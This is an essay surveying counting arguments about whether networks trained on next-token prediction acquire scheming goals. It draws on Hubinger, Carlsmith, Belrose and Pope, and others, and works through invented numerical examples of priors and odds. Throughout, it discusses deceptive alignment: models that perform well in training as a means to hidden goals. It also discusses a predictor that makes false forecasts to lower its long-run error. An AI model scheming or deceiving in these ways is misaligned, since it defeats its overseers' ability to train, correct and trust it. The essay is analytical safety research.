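# Counting arguments about the goals of networks trained on next-token prediction

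## Next-token training and the goals that would fit it

A counting argument predicts what a process will produce from the number of possibilities of each kind. For example, if a bag holds ninety-nine black balls and one white one, a ball drawn at random will probably be black. AI safety researchers have applied this reasoning to the goals a neural network might acquire in training. They argue that very many goals would lead a network to do well in training, but only a few of those are goals the developers intended, so training will probably produce a goal they did not intend.

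The argument takes a simple form for language models, because developers first train them only to predict the next piece of a text. A network might predict well because that is its goal. It might also have a goal about something else, such as the number of paperclips, and predict well because good predictions serve that goal. According to the counting argument, goals about other things vastly outnumber goals about prediction, so a trained network is more likely to have one of them. Critics object to the step from "more numerous" to "more probable". Much of the disagreement comes from whether people count goals, functions, programs or settings of the network's weights.

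### What pretraining scores

Pretraining is the first stage in the making of a language model. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network receives the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss scores those probabilities against the token that actually came next:

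loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

The sum runs over all N positions in the text. A network that gave the actual next token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit at that position, and one that gave it 1/1,024 has a loss of 10 bits. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, it computes how a slight change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss on a small batch of text, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce that loss. The average loss never reaches zero, because most texts could have continued in several ways. It is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each continuation follows.

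The parameters are the network's numerical weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Each setting of the weights determines a function, which gives a list of probabilities for every possible context. Many settings can determine the same function. For example, in a layer with ten hidden units, reordering the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the layer computes, and there are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders. Counting settings can therefore give a very different result from counting functions, and experiments on small networks suggest that some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

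The loss depends on the function only at the contexts that occur in the training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 possible contexts of ten tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains almost none of them. Most of the missing ones are gibberish, but some are ordinary text that hasn't been written yet, such as sentences in tomorrow's newspaper. Two functions can agree on every training context, and so have the same loss, but differ everywhere else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) accepts that someone who knows only that a model's training task was prediction cannot rule out any behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In practice, networks do carry patterns over to new text. Something besides the loss must explain this, and the dispute over counting arguments is largely about what it is.

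### Learned optimizers

Claims about a network's goal depend on what it means for a network to have one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave an influential account. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Producing good results is not enough, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without doing any searching. SGD is an optimizer over parameters, and the network it produces might be an optimizer too, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer" (more plainly, a learned optimizer). There would then be two objectives. The base objective is the one the developers chose, here a low cross-entropy loss. The mesa-objective is the network's own, which nobody chose.

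Their toy example of how the two objectives can differ is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score throughout training. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals lead to different places. Richer data would remove this ambiguity, but there is a second one because SGD evaluates a network only by its outputs. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns the lamp on. An agent with the goal of pressing the button and an agent with the goal of lighting the lamp behave identically, so a score computed from their behaviour cannot distinguish them.

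In 2019 it was an open question whether training tends to produce learned optimizers, and Hubinger and colleagues offered only a toy model of it. In the model, SGD has P bits of optimization to spread over N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that performs x bits of search itself uses f(x) of those bits, so each situation receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. Adding internal search increases this total as long as f′(x) is smaller than N. A network therefore gains more from doing its own search when the task is more varied, and internet text is about as varied as tasks get. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting people, who plan, may require machinery that can plan. They also say that the model makes many questionable simplifications, and it gives no probability that any actual network is a learned optimizer.

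### Prediction goals and outcome goals

Suppose that pretraining has produced a network with a goal. It is a prediction goal if it is about the accuracy of the network's own predictions, and an outcome goal if it is about how the world turns out, such as how many paperclips exist. A network might aim at long-run accuracy and give worse predictions now to make later ones easier. This is a prediction goal by the definition above, but Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues classify most networks of this kind as deceptive agents.

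An outcome goal does not by itself produce good predictions. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that an agent whose goal is not prediction either loses accuracy by trying to do something else or predicts well in order to survive training. They expect further training to weed out goals that only approximate prediction, such as a preference for grammatical sentences, because actual prediction eventually does better. That leaves scheming as the way an outcome goal could survive training. Scheming means doing well in training as a means to a goal of one's own, and several sources call it deceptive alignment.

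A scheming network must meet three conditions to match the loss of a network with a prediction goal. Its goal must extend beyond the present prediction, or it would gain nothing by waiting. It must know that a training process is shaping it and what that process rewards. And it must have some reason to think that predicting well now will serve its goal later. Hubinger and colleagues set out nearly these conditions in 2019. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists similar prerequisites, except that its version of the last one is specifically about gaining power.

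The 2019 paper illustrates the incentive with a 3-by-3 grid. Training rewards an agent for reaching corner A, while the agent's own goal is to reach corner B in as many of the five rounds as possible. During the first two rounds, any wrong move leads training to replace the agent's goal with "reach A"; after that, nothing can change the agent. If it heads straight for B, it gets there once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it gets there three times. The agent has a reason to visit A only if it cares about later rounds, knows that training could change it, and expects training to end.

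Pretraining supplies these conditions less readily than some other kinds of training. The loss concerns the next token and does not directly reward plans for the future. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think a network's knowledge of its own situation makes only a small difference to how well it predicts text. Such knowledge could help it predict papers about machine learning, for instance, or guess how curators filtered the data. In a comment on their post, Jacob Pfau objected that the benefit should grow as developers clean their data more strictly. Hubinger replied that he meant only that such knowledge matters less in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, where a model acts directly in the world.

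Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, goes further and calls both long-term goals and this kind of self-knowledge very unlikely in pretraining. But a network that predicts people well must somehow model long-term planning, and Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues warn that SGD might repurpose the machinery that does this. They also expect self-knowledge to arrive eventually, because it improves predictions. None of these claims is based on measurements.

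### The argument and what it presupposes

For a network trained only to predict, the counting argument runs as follows.

1. Very many outcome goals would lead a capable network to predict its training text well, since good prediction would serve almost any of them.
2. Few prediction goals fit the same text.
3. Training has no strong preference between the two kinds of goal.
4. So training probably selects an outcome goal.

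These premises adapt Carlsmith's argument about models trained to get high reward, which compares schemers with every other kind of model. Premise 1 keeps his condition that scheming is a good strategy for a wide range of goals. Hubinger and colleagues had already expressed the underlying idea, writing that when many objectives fit the training data equally well, most learned optimizers that do well will match the base objective on those data but not beyond them.

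Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, because the number of goals on each side depends on how finely one divides them. A predictor's target could be whatever is in the training set, whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, or whichever data stream most probably produced the current input. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats these as different ways for a network to generalize its task to new situations, and more are possible. The goal of making paperclips can likewise be divided into making steel ones and making brass ones. This dependence on how possibilities are divided leads to some well-known paradoxes about assigning equal probabilities.

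The argument depends mostly on premise 3. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a short post on the general form of such arguments, points out that "random" has no meaning until someone describes the sampling process. We know how that process works when drawing balls from a bag. SGD, however, starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, so any goal that appears is a by-product of training rather than a draw from a list of goals.

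All of this assumes that the network has a goal, which is disputed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several things a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics and a simulator of human characters. Neither of these needs a goal of its own, though the paper later sets both possibilities aside for very capable models. Carlsmith assumes goal-directedness and says that the assumption is not innocuous.

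Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject it. They defend "goal reductionism", on which a network learns many habits that particular contexts trigger, and "its goal" is an observer's summary of the resulting behaviour. Their example is an imaginary hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans, runs each through a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. This system searches for plans and has an explicit objective. Yet as the number of plans grows, Belrose and Pope expect it to find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate, rather than to blackmail the management into cancelling surgery.

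A defender of the counting argument could reply that the classifier of past plans in this thought experiment is a poor model of what a very capable network would learn. But the example does show that the 2019 definition of an optimizer is weaker than what the counting argument requires. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Even if we assume that the network has a goal, the number of possible goals of a given kind may not tell us how likely the network is to have one of that kind.

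### From counts to odds

A prior is the probability assigned to each possibility before seeing the data. An inductive bias is whatever makes training more likely to produce one solution than another when both fit the data equally well. A simplicity prior gives a description of L bits a weight proportional to 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Choosing the bits of a program by coin flips would produce weights of this sort. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities get equal probability when nothing known favours one of them. If this principle is applied to individual goals, and a large majority of them are outcome goals, then training has a high probability of producing an outcome goal.

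Bayes' rule shows what else matters. It gives each goal a weight equal to its prior weight times the probability that a network with that goal would assign to the data. Adding up the weights within each kind, and writing each sum as a number times an average, gives

odds of outcome goal to prediction goal = (n_O / n_P) × (w_O / w_P) × (d_O / d_P)

where n is the number of goals of a kind, w their average prior weight and d how well they fit the data on average (with heavier goals counting for more in that average). Training is not literally Bayesian. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes it in much the same terms, as selection for behaviour combined with implicit priors, and notes the resemblance to Bayesian updating.

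Suppose there are a million outcome goals for every prediction goal, the average outcome goal has one ten-millionth the weight of the average prediction goal, and both kinds fit the data equally well. The odds of an outcome goal are then 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1, or one to ten, which is a probability of about 9 percent. With equal weights, the odds would be a million to one. Under a simplicity prior, a description only about 23 bits longer is enough to reduce a goal's weight by a factor of ten million.

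A larger count of goals may barely change the odds. If one outcome goal has a weight of 2^−10, adding a million more complicated ones at 2^−40 each increases the number of outcome goals a millionfold but raises their total weight by less than a tenth of one percent. Anyone who argues from the count therefore has to address the weights of the goals that make it large.

Counting arguments usually deal with fit by counting only goals that reach the same loss, which sets d_O / d_P to one, a substantial assumption. A network with a loss of L bits per token assigns a text of N tokens a probability of 2^−NL, so over a trillion tokens, a gap of a billionth of a bit per token adds up to 1,000 bits, or a factor of 2^1000 in probability. SGD does not perform exact Bayesian inference and probably cannot resolve so small a gap. But if scheming makes a network appreciably less accurate, the worse fit could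 outweigh a very large count.

In a comment under *The behavioral selection model*, a reader argues for a stricter rule, under which counting arguments are valid only if they rest on the neural network prior. This prior is the probability of each solution before training, and researchers usually take it from randomly initialized parameters. The rule would settle how to weight the solutions, since developers choose the distribution from which they draw those parameters. It would also require measuring the share of parameter space that yields networks with each kind of goal, and a list of conceivable goals does not contain that information.

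## Hubinger's count of models, and how it changes for a text predictor

One way to weight the possibilities is by how much information it takes to specify each kind of model. Evan Hubinger did this in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), an edited transcript of a talk he gave to several groups of safety researchers. He considered models trained on complicated objectives, such as doing what people want, and concluded that scheming is the default result of machine learning. About six months later, he and four co-authors applied the same analysis to networks trained to predict text and found the case for scheming much weaker.

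### Three reasons to do well in training

Hubinger assumes very thorough training. In one experiment, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right-hand edge of the screen because the coin its developers wanted it to collect always lay there. Developers can fix that mistake by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines them fixing every such mistake, until only a model that fully understands the training objective does well. But a model can understand an objective without having it as a goal. He describes three kinds of model that would pass, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible:

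- Jesus Christ follows the Bible because he already wants what God wants. The corresponding model has the training objective built into its weights as its goal.
- Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it to find out. The corresponding model has a pointer to the objective. Its goal is to do what some source in the world specifies, and it works out what that is as it runs.
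- Blaise Pascal follows the Bible to stay out of hell. The corresponding model has some other goal and schemes.

All three behave identically in training, so they get the same loss. Hubinger then counts how many models of each kind there are. There is essentially one Christ, because only one goal matches God's exactly. There are several Luthers, because different copies or readings of the Bible would lead to the same behaviour. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, provided that he cares about it over the long term and expects punishment if he disobeys. Hubinger infers that it probably takes fewer bits to specify a Pascal than either of the others.

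Critics questioned the count of one. Charlie Steiner commented that he would want a model that could handle situations too complicated for him to understand, not an exact copy of himself. Hubinger agreed but replied that there is still approximately one such model, because its objective has to match exactly. Steiner answered that there are several ways to extend a person's wishes to new situations, though he accepted that schemers would be far more varied. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, said the count of one was plainly wrong in terms of weights, because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Each of the three kinds of model then contains an enormous number of settings, so "one, several, very many" no longer gives the ratio between them. Greenblatt thought a better argument might be possible if "bits" referred to the share of randomly initialized networks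 that fall into each kind.

### Why the route through training matters

The count is of little use for predicting what training produces unless SGD tends to reach the same kind of model whatever route it takes, which Hubinger calls low path dependence. Under high path dependence, two runs can fit the training data equally well and still generalize differently because of something that happened during training.

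Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the same data got versions that sometimes performed very differently on new tasks. Repeated runs of reinforcement learning often vary in the same way. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites "grokking", in which a network learning arithmetic may give poor answers on new problems for a long time, then settle on an exact algorithm. He also cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD and random sampling of weights tend to produce similar functions. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

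Someone in the audience noted that the grokking in his example disappeared without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Hubinger took this as a sign of a built-in preference for simple solutions, but said that without the penalty the gradient might be too small for anything to happen. The example is therefore stronger evidence about SGD combined with weight decay than about SGD alone.

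If path dependence is low, training can be approximated as choosing the simplest model that fits the data, so it makes sense to compare complexities. Hubinger's argument for high path dependence involves no counting. A model first acquires rough goals that correlate with the training objective, then learns about the training process. He argues that the quickest way for SGD to improve the model is then to extend its rough goals into the distant future, because a model that wants coins in the distant future has a reason to do whatever training rewards now. But this requires the model to understand training before its goals match the objective. Hubinger remarks that an objective as simple as predicting the world might be easy to learn early, which would remove any benefit from becoming a schemer.

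### From counting models to measuring objectives

Hubinger restates the count by dividing a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. The world model is what it knows about how things work, and the optimization procedure finds ways to achieve an objective given that knowledge. The length of the model's description is then roughly

length = world model + optimization procedure + objective

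All three kinds of model need to understand the world and solve problems equally well, so he takes the first two terms to be the same for each and only the objectives to differ. A Christ has to contain the whole training objective. A Luther has to contain the shortest pointer that always leads to the right thing, and a Pascal needs only the simplest long-term goal, perhaps one about paperclips or gold coins.

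Under a simplicity prior, a model's weight halves with each extra bit of length. If, to use invented figures, the pointer takes 30 bits and the simplest long-term goal takes 10, the simplest schemer has 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the simplest Luther. A more complicated training objective makes the Christ longer, and probably the Luther too, but doesn't change the Pascal. This is why Hubinger expects training to favor scheming eventually as objectives grow more complex. He doesn't estimate the gap, but he thinks a modest change to training might overcome a gap of 10 bits, while one of 10,000 bits might require developers to rebuild the whole process.

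Scheming has one clear disadvantage in this analysis: it is slower, because a schemer must use extra computation to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should cooperate for now. Hubinger doubts that a preference for fast models would help much. He points to experiments on a translation task in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data had the worst loss on new data. A commenter replied that computation is always limited, so faster models should still have an advantage among those that generalize well. The translation result shows only that choosing the smallest model that fits hurts generalization. A milder preference for speed might hurt it much less.

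Robert Kirk objected to the claim that the world models cancel out. A schemer can satisfy the training objective only if its world model contains a full specification of that objective and some way to pick it out. If the other kinds of model don't need this, the schemer's world model is longer than theirs. If every world model contains the specification, a model with the intended goal can refer to it, and its objective may be as short as the schemer's.

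Hubinger had answered a similar question at the talk. He said that a schemer needs more computation but not a longer description, because its weights hold general knowledge and an ability to reason, which it uses to derive the training objective each time it runs. The objective exists only in its activations, the temporary values a network computes for a particular input.

This explains how a schemer could avoid a longer world model, but a Luther can also derive the objective as it runs. The remaining question is whether the Luther's pointer is longer than the simplest long-term goal. Hubinger thinks a correct pointer is hard to specify because so many are nearly correct. A model might learn to follow whatever a certain computer stores, or whatever the head of the company says, and training would have to correct each error. He compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees,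 which is usually its mother. Kirk thinks the model already has a concept of the training objective and can refer to it as easily as to paperclips. They disagree about how networks represent things, and a count of goals gives no evidence about that.

### Whether the simplest member can stand for its class

One version of Hubinger's argument counts every schemer, while the other compares lengths using only the simplest one. He says that under simplicity priors, the simplest member of a class approximates the whole class fairly well. Belrose and Pope's side called this step probably wrong in the later debate over their essay.

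An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on it. Suppose there is one prediction goal, which takes 10 bits to describe, and 2^(L−8) outcome goals at each description length L from 10 to 40 bits. That makes four outcome goals at 10 bits, eight at 11 bits, and so on, for a total of 2^33 − 4. The raw count therefore favours outcome goals by about 8.6 billion to one.

Under a simplicity prior, each goal of L bits has weight 2^−L. The outcome goals at any one length therefore have a combined weight of 2^(L−8) × 2^−L = 2^−8. There are 31 lengths, which gives

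outcome goals: 31 × 2^−8 = 31/256

prediction goal: 2^−10 = 1/1,024

odds: (31/256) × 1,024 = 124 to one

The prior has reduced the odds from billions to 124. Comparing only the simplest goals would reduce them to one to one, because the shortest outcome goal and the prediction goal are both 10 bits long.

Using the simplest member to approximate the whole class fails here because the number of outcome goals doubles with each extra bit. This exactly offsets the halving of each goal's weight, so the long goals together matter as much as the short ones. If the number grew by only 50% with each bit, starting from the same four, the raw count would be about 2.3 million to one and the odds about 16 to one. About three quarters of the weight would come from goals of 14 bits or fewer, so the short goals would be a reasonable guide. Hubinger's approximation thus requires the number of goals to grow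 more slowly than their weights shrink.

The example has also treated the two sides unequally so far, by giving the prediction goal only one description. Longer descriptions could express the same goal, for instance by adding instructions that change nothing. Suppose the goal has 2^(L−10) descriptions at each length L from 10 to 40 bits. Each length then contributes 2^−10, and the total weight is 31 × 2^−10. The odds fall to 2^−8 / 2^−10, or four to one. Counting about two billion descriptions of the prediction goal instead of one therefore changes the odds by a factor of 31.

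A comment by Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, helps explain why a class can weigh so much more than its simplest member. He imagined a specification that reads "The goal is" and then stops, so that the goal is whatever bits happen to come next in the computer's memory. This specification is shorter than one that names a particular goal. A process that picks a goal at random is therefore simple, even though most of the goals it produces are not. In the example above, the outcome goals together weigh about as much as a single three-bit description, while the shortest of them takes ten bits to describe. Byrnes concludes that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument.

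That seems right as long as the slot exists and most ways of filling it would work. In the example, one in every 256 strings is an outcome goal and one in every 1,024 describes the prediction goal. These fractions are invented, and the final odds of four to one are their ratio. The fractions for a real network are unknown. Byrnes also limits his claim to AI systems that can already plan and deceive effectively. He agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence when scheming is not a realistic option for a system.

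### What a text predictor might be inside

Hubinger's talk was about training objectives in general. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues ask what the same comparison implies for a network trained only to predict text. They list nine things such a network might be and discard four on the grounds that those four could not reach human level on other cognitive tasks.

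One of the four is a loose collection of heuristics, which they reject because predicting people should require some optimization. They reject two others, a model of how tokens follow one another and a simulator that chooses from a stock of human characters, because a good predictor of text has to predict the world behind the text. The last is an agent that pursues a stand-in for accuracy, such as correct grammar. These exclusions concern very capable models. A smaller network could well be a collection of heuristics, in which case the comparison among the remaining five would not apply to it.

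To compare those five, the paper introduces the idea of a "camera", meaning whatever part or feature of the world a model tracks. A model whose goal is paperclips has a camera that counts them. The five differ in what their cameras track and in how they choose an output based on what they predict the camera will show.

| Possible structure | What its camera tracks | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
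| Agent that minimizes its loss | The contents of the training set, on the assumption that it is in training | Picks the output with the lowest expected loss |
| Agent that maximizes long-run accuracy | Its prompts over a long period and their correct continuations | Picks the policy with the best total accuracy |
| Scheming agent | Whatever its goal is about, such as the number of paperclips | Picks the output that leads to the best result for that goal |
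| General inductor | Every computable process that might be producing its data | Averages their predictions, weighted by how probable each process is |
| Predictor with fixed physical cameras | A particular source, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | Gives the most likely next observation |

The candidates that do not scheme are the loss-minimizing agent, the general inductor and the predictor with fixed cameras. Each could be like a Christ or a Luther, depending on how the network encodes its camera. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare all these versions, as a group, with the schemer.

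### A short goal and a complicated camera

They think scheming is less likely here mainly because the prediction goal is short. They measure its length assuming the model already has a good world model, since a schemer and an honest predictor both need one. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text is in learning about the world. Once a network has that knowledge, they argue, it takes very little more to specify that it should minimize cross-entropy loss. The goal of satisfying human preferences would take more to specify, because even a perfect world model leaves open which facts count as someone's preferences.

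Both of Hubinger's arguments for scheming are much weaker when the training objective is not complicated. If path dependence is high, a network might learn the prediction goal before it understands training. If path dependence is low, the prediction goal may be at least as simple as any long-term goal, so a bias towards simplicity would not favour a long-term goal.

The worked example shows a weakness in the low-path-dependence part of this reasoning. In that example, the shortest outcome goal and the shortest prediction goal were equally long, yet the odds favoured outcome goals by 124 to one, or by four to one when the prediction goal had more descriptions. The prediction goal can therefore be as short as the simplest outcome goal and still be less likely than all outcome goals together. To compete with them, its total weight, counting all its variants and all the ways of writing them,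 must be comparable to theirs.

The paper's other reasons, mentioned earlier, are that knowledge of its own situation helps a network little in pretraining and that the loss does not directly reward plans for the future. Even without understanding its own situation, a network might predict how a person who did understand it would act. But Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues add that under low path dependence, where SGD finds the simplest model that fits the data, that model could be a schemer whether or not self-knowledge would be useful on its own.

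They also worry about the camera, meaning the link between the predictor's world model and the text it sees. How developers gathered the training text is a fact about the world, and a good world model may include it. But the predictor also needs a rule for cases the training text does not settle, such as when its input could come from several data streams or when no humans are left to curate the data. Many rules agree on the training text, and the predictor has to contain enough information to choose one of them.

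The shortest rule is probably the general inductor's, which considers every process that could be producing the data. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues do not want this rule, because such a model might infer that its input comes from a simulation and predict whatever the simulation would show next. A predictor that avoids this has to contain some restriction to physical sources, which makes its description longer. A schemer doesn't need the restriction, because it can work out as it runs which way of extending the data would best serve its goal. Hubinger and colleagues fear that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be the shortest way to describe a rule that looks sensible.

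A schemer also needs a camera, because to pursue paperclips in every situation, it has to know what would count as a paperclip in each one. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues therefore think the likelihood of scheming depends mostly on which camera is simpler to specify. They suggest that developers could help by collecting data in a more straightforward way, or by training a separate model to translate facts about the world into the text that the source would produce.

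Greenblatt thinks this suggestion shows that something is wrong with the argument. If simplicity of the goal matters so much, scheming should be considerably less likely in a network trained on every page linked from Reddit with more than three upvotes than in one trained on the messy mixtures that AI companies use. If the messy procedure took 50 more bits to describe, a simplicity prior would shift the odds by a factor of about 10^15. Greenblatt finds such an effect very implausible. He argues that a network would not reason explicitly about the details of data collection, because it would have absorbed them in many separate places. He also doubts that a prediction goal is special in this respect, since a model trained by reinforcement learning might have an equally simple concept of something very close to its reward.

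His objection is strong if a network's knowledge of its data source is spread across its weights. The source would then add nothing to the length of a separate goal, so shortening the source's description would achieve little. Comparing cameras makes sense only for a network that stores its goal separately from the rest of what it has learned.

### The agent that wants accuracy in the long run

An agent that maximizes long-run accuracy is hard to place on either side of the count, because it has a prediction goal but may also have a reason to mislead people. The comments under *deceptive alignment and homuncularity*, a dialogue held at the end of 2023, quote *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a machine that gives "whichever answer minimizes projected predictive error". If its answers affect events, a machine that minimizes its total error over many days may reduce that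 error by making the world more predictable.

Suppose an honest forecast gives such an agent a loss of 1 bit today and 2 bits on each of the next ten days, for a total of 21. A false forecast gives it a loss of 5 bits today but calms everyone down, so its loss is only 1 bit on each of the next ten days, for a total of 15. An agent that cares about all eleven days makes the false forecast, and one that cares only about today makes the honest one.

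Pretraining on a fixed body of text offers no such trades, because no prediction changes the text that comes later. An agent that cares about long-run accuracy and understands this would predict every token as well as it could, so its loss would match that of an agent that cares only about the current token. The long-run agent already wants present accuracy, so it would do well more easily than a paperclip maximizer, which does well only if it knows about training and expects cooperation to further its goal. If the long-run agent wrongly believed that its outputs could influence later text, it might sacrifice some accuracy, and SGD would tend to correct this. Otherwise the loss gives no reason to expect one of the two accuracy-seeking agents over the other, and they would behave differently only once people started acting on the predictions.

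Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues group most such agents with the schemers, which affects the totals. In the version of the example with odds of four to one, suppose that half the weight of the prediction goals belongs to goals about long-run accuracy. The odds of an outcome goal are still four to one. But if the question is whether the network might deliberately make worse predictions for the sake of something later, the long-run agents are counted with the agents that have outcome goals, and the odds become 4.5 to 0.5, or nine to one.

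### How likely scheming is in a pure predictor

Even at the 2022 talk, Hubinger treated pretraining as an exception to his general conclusion about scheming. He guessed, without much confidence, that future pretrained language models would not scheme, mainly because their objective is so simple. In the comments, though, he gave about a 70 percent chance that developers would eventually get a scheming model if they kept scaling up GPT-style language modelling forever, and a 30 percent chance of scheming language models if such modelling were the first path to transformative AI. He did not count characters that a model only simulates, and he asked readers not to take the figures too seriously.

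Hubinger gave a much lower figure in the comments under *deceptive alignment and homuncularity*, a dialogue published about a year after it took place. He wrote that he had been fairly convinced since mid-2022 that pretraining, even with some light training afterwards, was unlikely to produce a coherent scheming agent, and he put the chance at about 1 percent. Greenblatt asked how this fitted with the earlier 30 percent. Hubinger replied that the earlier figure also covered models with more training on top. He agreed that 1 percent was probably too low and raised it to 5 percent, in line with the 5 to 10 percent he had given in another talk.

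Fine-tuning a network to be helpful can bring back a complicated objective, because the network then has to encode which kind of text people want from it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think this could take more bits than encoding a schemer with a simple goal.

Greenblatt's own estimate for pure pretraining was also around 5 percent, though he was unsure of it. The estimate applies only if pretraining alone, without reinforcement learning or long written reasoning, produces systems that can replace all human experts. Scheming seems possible to him in that case because such a network would have to do a great deal of reasoning internally, where nobody could read it. He agrees that scheming is less likely in a pure predictor than in a model trained by reinforcement learning, but he gives little weight to the simplicity of the prediction goal. He finds it more plausible that such a network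 would lack knowledge of its situation and have no long-term goals.

The invented example gave odds of 4 to 1, while a 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. These differ by a factor of 76, or a little over six bits. Deriving a forecast from the lengths of goals would require knowing those lengths, and the number of goals at each length, to within a few bits.

Experience with actual models has not settled the matter either. Alex Turner, who took part in the dialogue, is sceptical of arguments for scheming. In the same comments, he claimed some credit because pretrained systems had still not shown agency that stayed consistent across contexts. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that hardly anyone had predicted they would, since the people Turner was criticizing had in mind future systems with much more reinforcement learning. Turner's observation is evidence against the idea that pretraining readily produces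 agents with obvious goals of their own. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because a network too weak to scheme would look like an ordinary predictor, and a capable schemer would try to look like one.

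## Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions, and the selection power of training

Hubinger's comparison depends on how long a description each kind of model needs. In his November 2023 report, Carlsmith states the counting argument without description lengths and then asks how much we can infer from the counts alone. He uses "reward" for any score that training uses to adjust a network, so a low cross-entropy loss counts as high reward.

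### The gold-coin example

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. A model could do well because it wants gold coins in that episode, because it wants something so closely correlated with gold coins that pursuing it also collects them, or because it wants the reward itself. Carlsmith argues that each of these requires a fairly specific goal. A schemer, by contrast, could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that scheming is a good strategy. On this argument, "more" schemers than non-schemers do well, so, other things equal, SGD should select a schemer.

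A network trained only to predict has fewer alternative goals. The goal of predicting accurately is nearly the same as the goal of getting a good score, because the score is the accuracy of the predictions.

### The strict version and the hazy version

The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, is that SGD probably selects a schemer because schemers are more numerous. He does not endorse it, because he can't see what would justify the inference. The conclusion would follow if SGD were equally likely to select any individual model that does well, but that requires all those models to get the same reward and to do equally well on anything else SGD favours. One could also appeal to the principle of indifference, since nobody knows which models SGD favours. Neither justification accounts for the differences between schemers as a class and other models, and SGD might be sensitive to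 those differences.

Carlsmith's analogy is guessing where Bob went for dinner. Suppose there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picks one of them at random, the chance that it is Chinese is 10 in 11. But if he prefers Mexican food, he may go to a Mexican restaurant. Someone who doesn't know his tastes might therefore give each cuisine a similar chance, whatever the number of restaurants. The numbers still matter a little, since a cuisine with more restaurants has more variety in quality.

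Carlsmith is persuaded by a weaker argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong further reason to expect training to avoid them. The number of goals that could lead to scheming matters because it makes the hypothesis more robust. He wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a model does well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that is only one goal among many.

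Carlsmith concedes that the hazy version is "unprincipled and informal" and says he would like someone to separate it into parts. He suspects that it may seem convincing to him partly because people around him take scheming seriously. Belrose and Pope reject both versions.

One way to separate the parts is to treat the hazy version as a mixture of two hypotheses about SGD:

probability of scheming = q × R/(R + 1) + (1 − q) × s

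Here q is the probability that SGD selects among the models that do well without regard to their class, and R is the number of schemers for each non-schemer. If SGD prefers one class, s is the probability that it prefers schemers. When q and s are both 50 percent and R is 10, the probability that SGD selects a schemer is about 70 percent. Raising R to 2^100 increases this only to 75 percent. When q and s are both 5 percent, the probability is just under 10 percent even if R is 2^100. Once R is large, the probability depends almost entirely on q and s, and we can't determine either by counting goals.

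Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25 percent that a model somewhat better than humans, with coherent goals and an understanding of its situation, would be a schemer. He assumes pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long tasks, so the figure does not apply to pretraining alone. An even split among the four kinds of model in the gold-coin example would also give 25 percent, though he doesn't derive his estimate that way. If the three kinds that don't scheme were merged into one, an even split would give 50 percent.

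### Car parts and gradient steps

Carlsmith argues that training will not necessarily miss the intended goal just because most goals are unintended, since training is a strong selection process. He illustrates this with an example he heard from Ben Garfinkel, that factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. The counting argument for scheming is more careful because it starts from the premise that training will narrow the possibilities to models that get high reward. The claim is then that most of those models are schemers.

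Training might select between the remaining models too. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals, or about 1.3 × 10^30, for every non-scheming goal. A random choice would almost certainly pick a schemer. But if each step of gradient descent can cut the space of goals by at least half, 100 steps would offset the imbalance, and SGD would favor a non-schemer if having one were worth 100 extra steps. Carlsmith made up the ratio, and his only source for the length of training is a friend's informal estimate that a model with over a trillion parameters might take more than a million steps to train.

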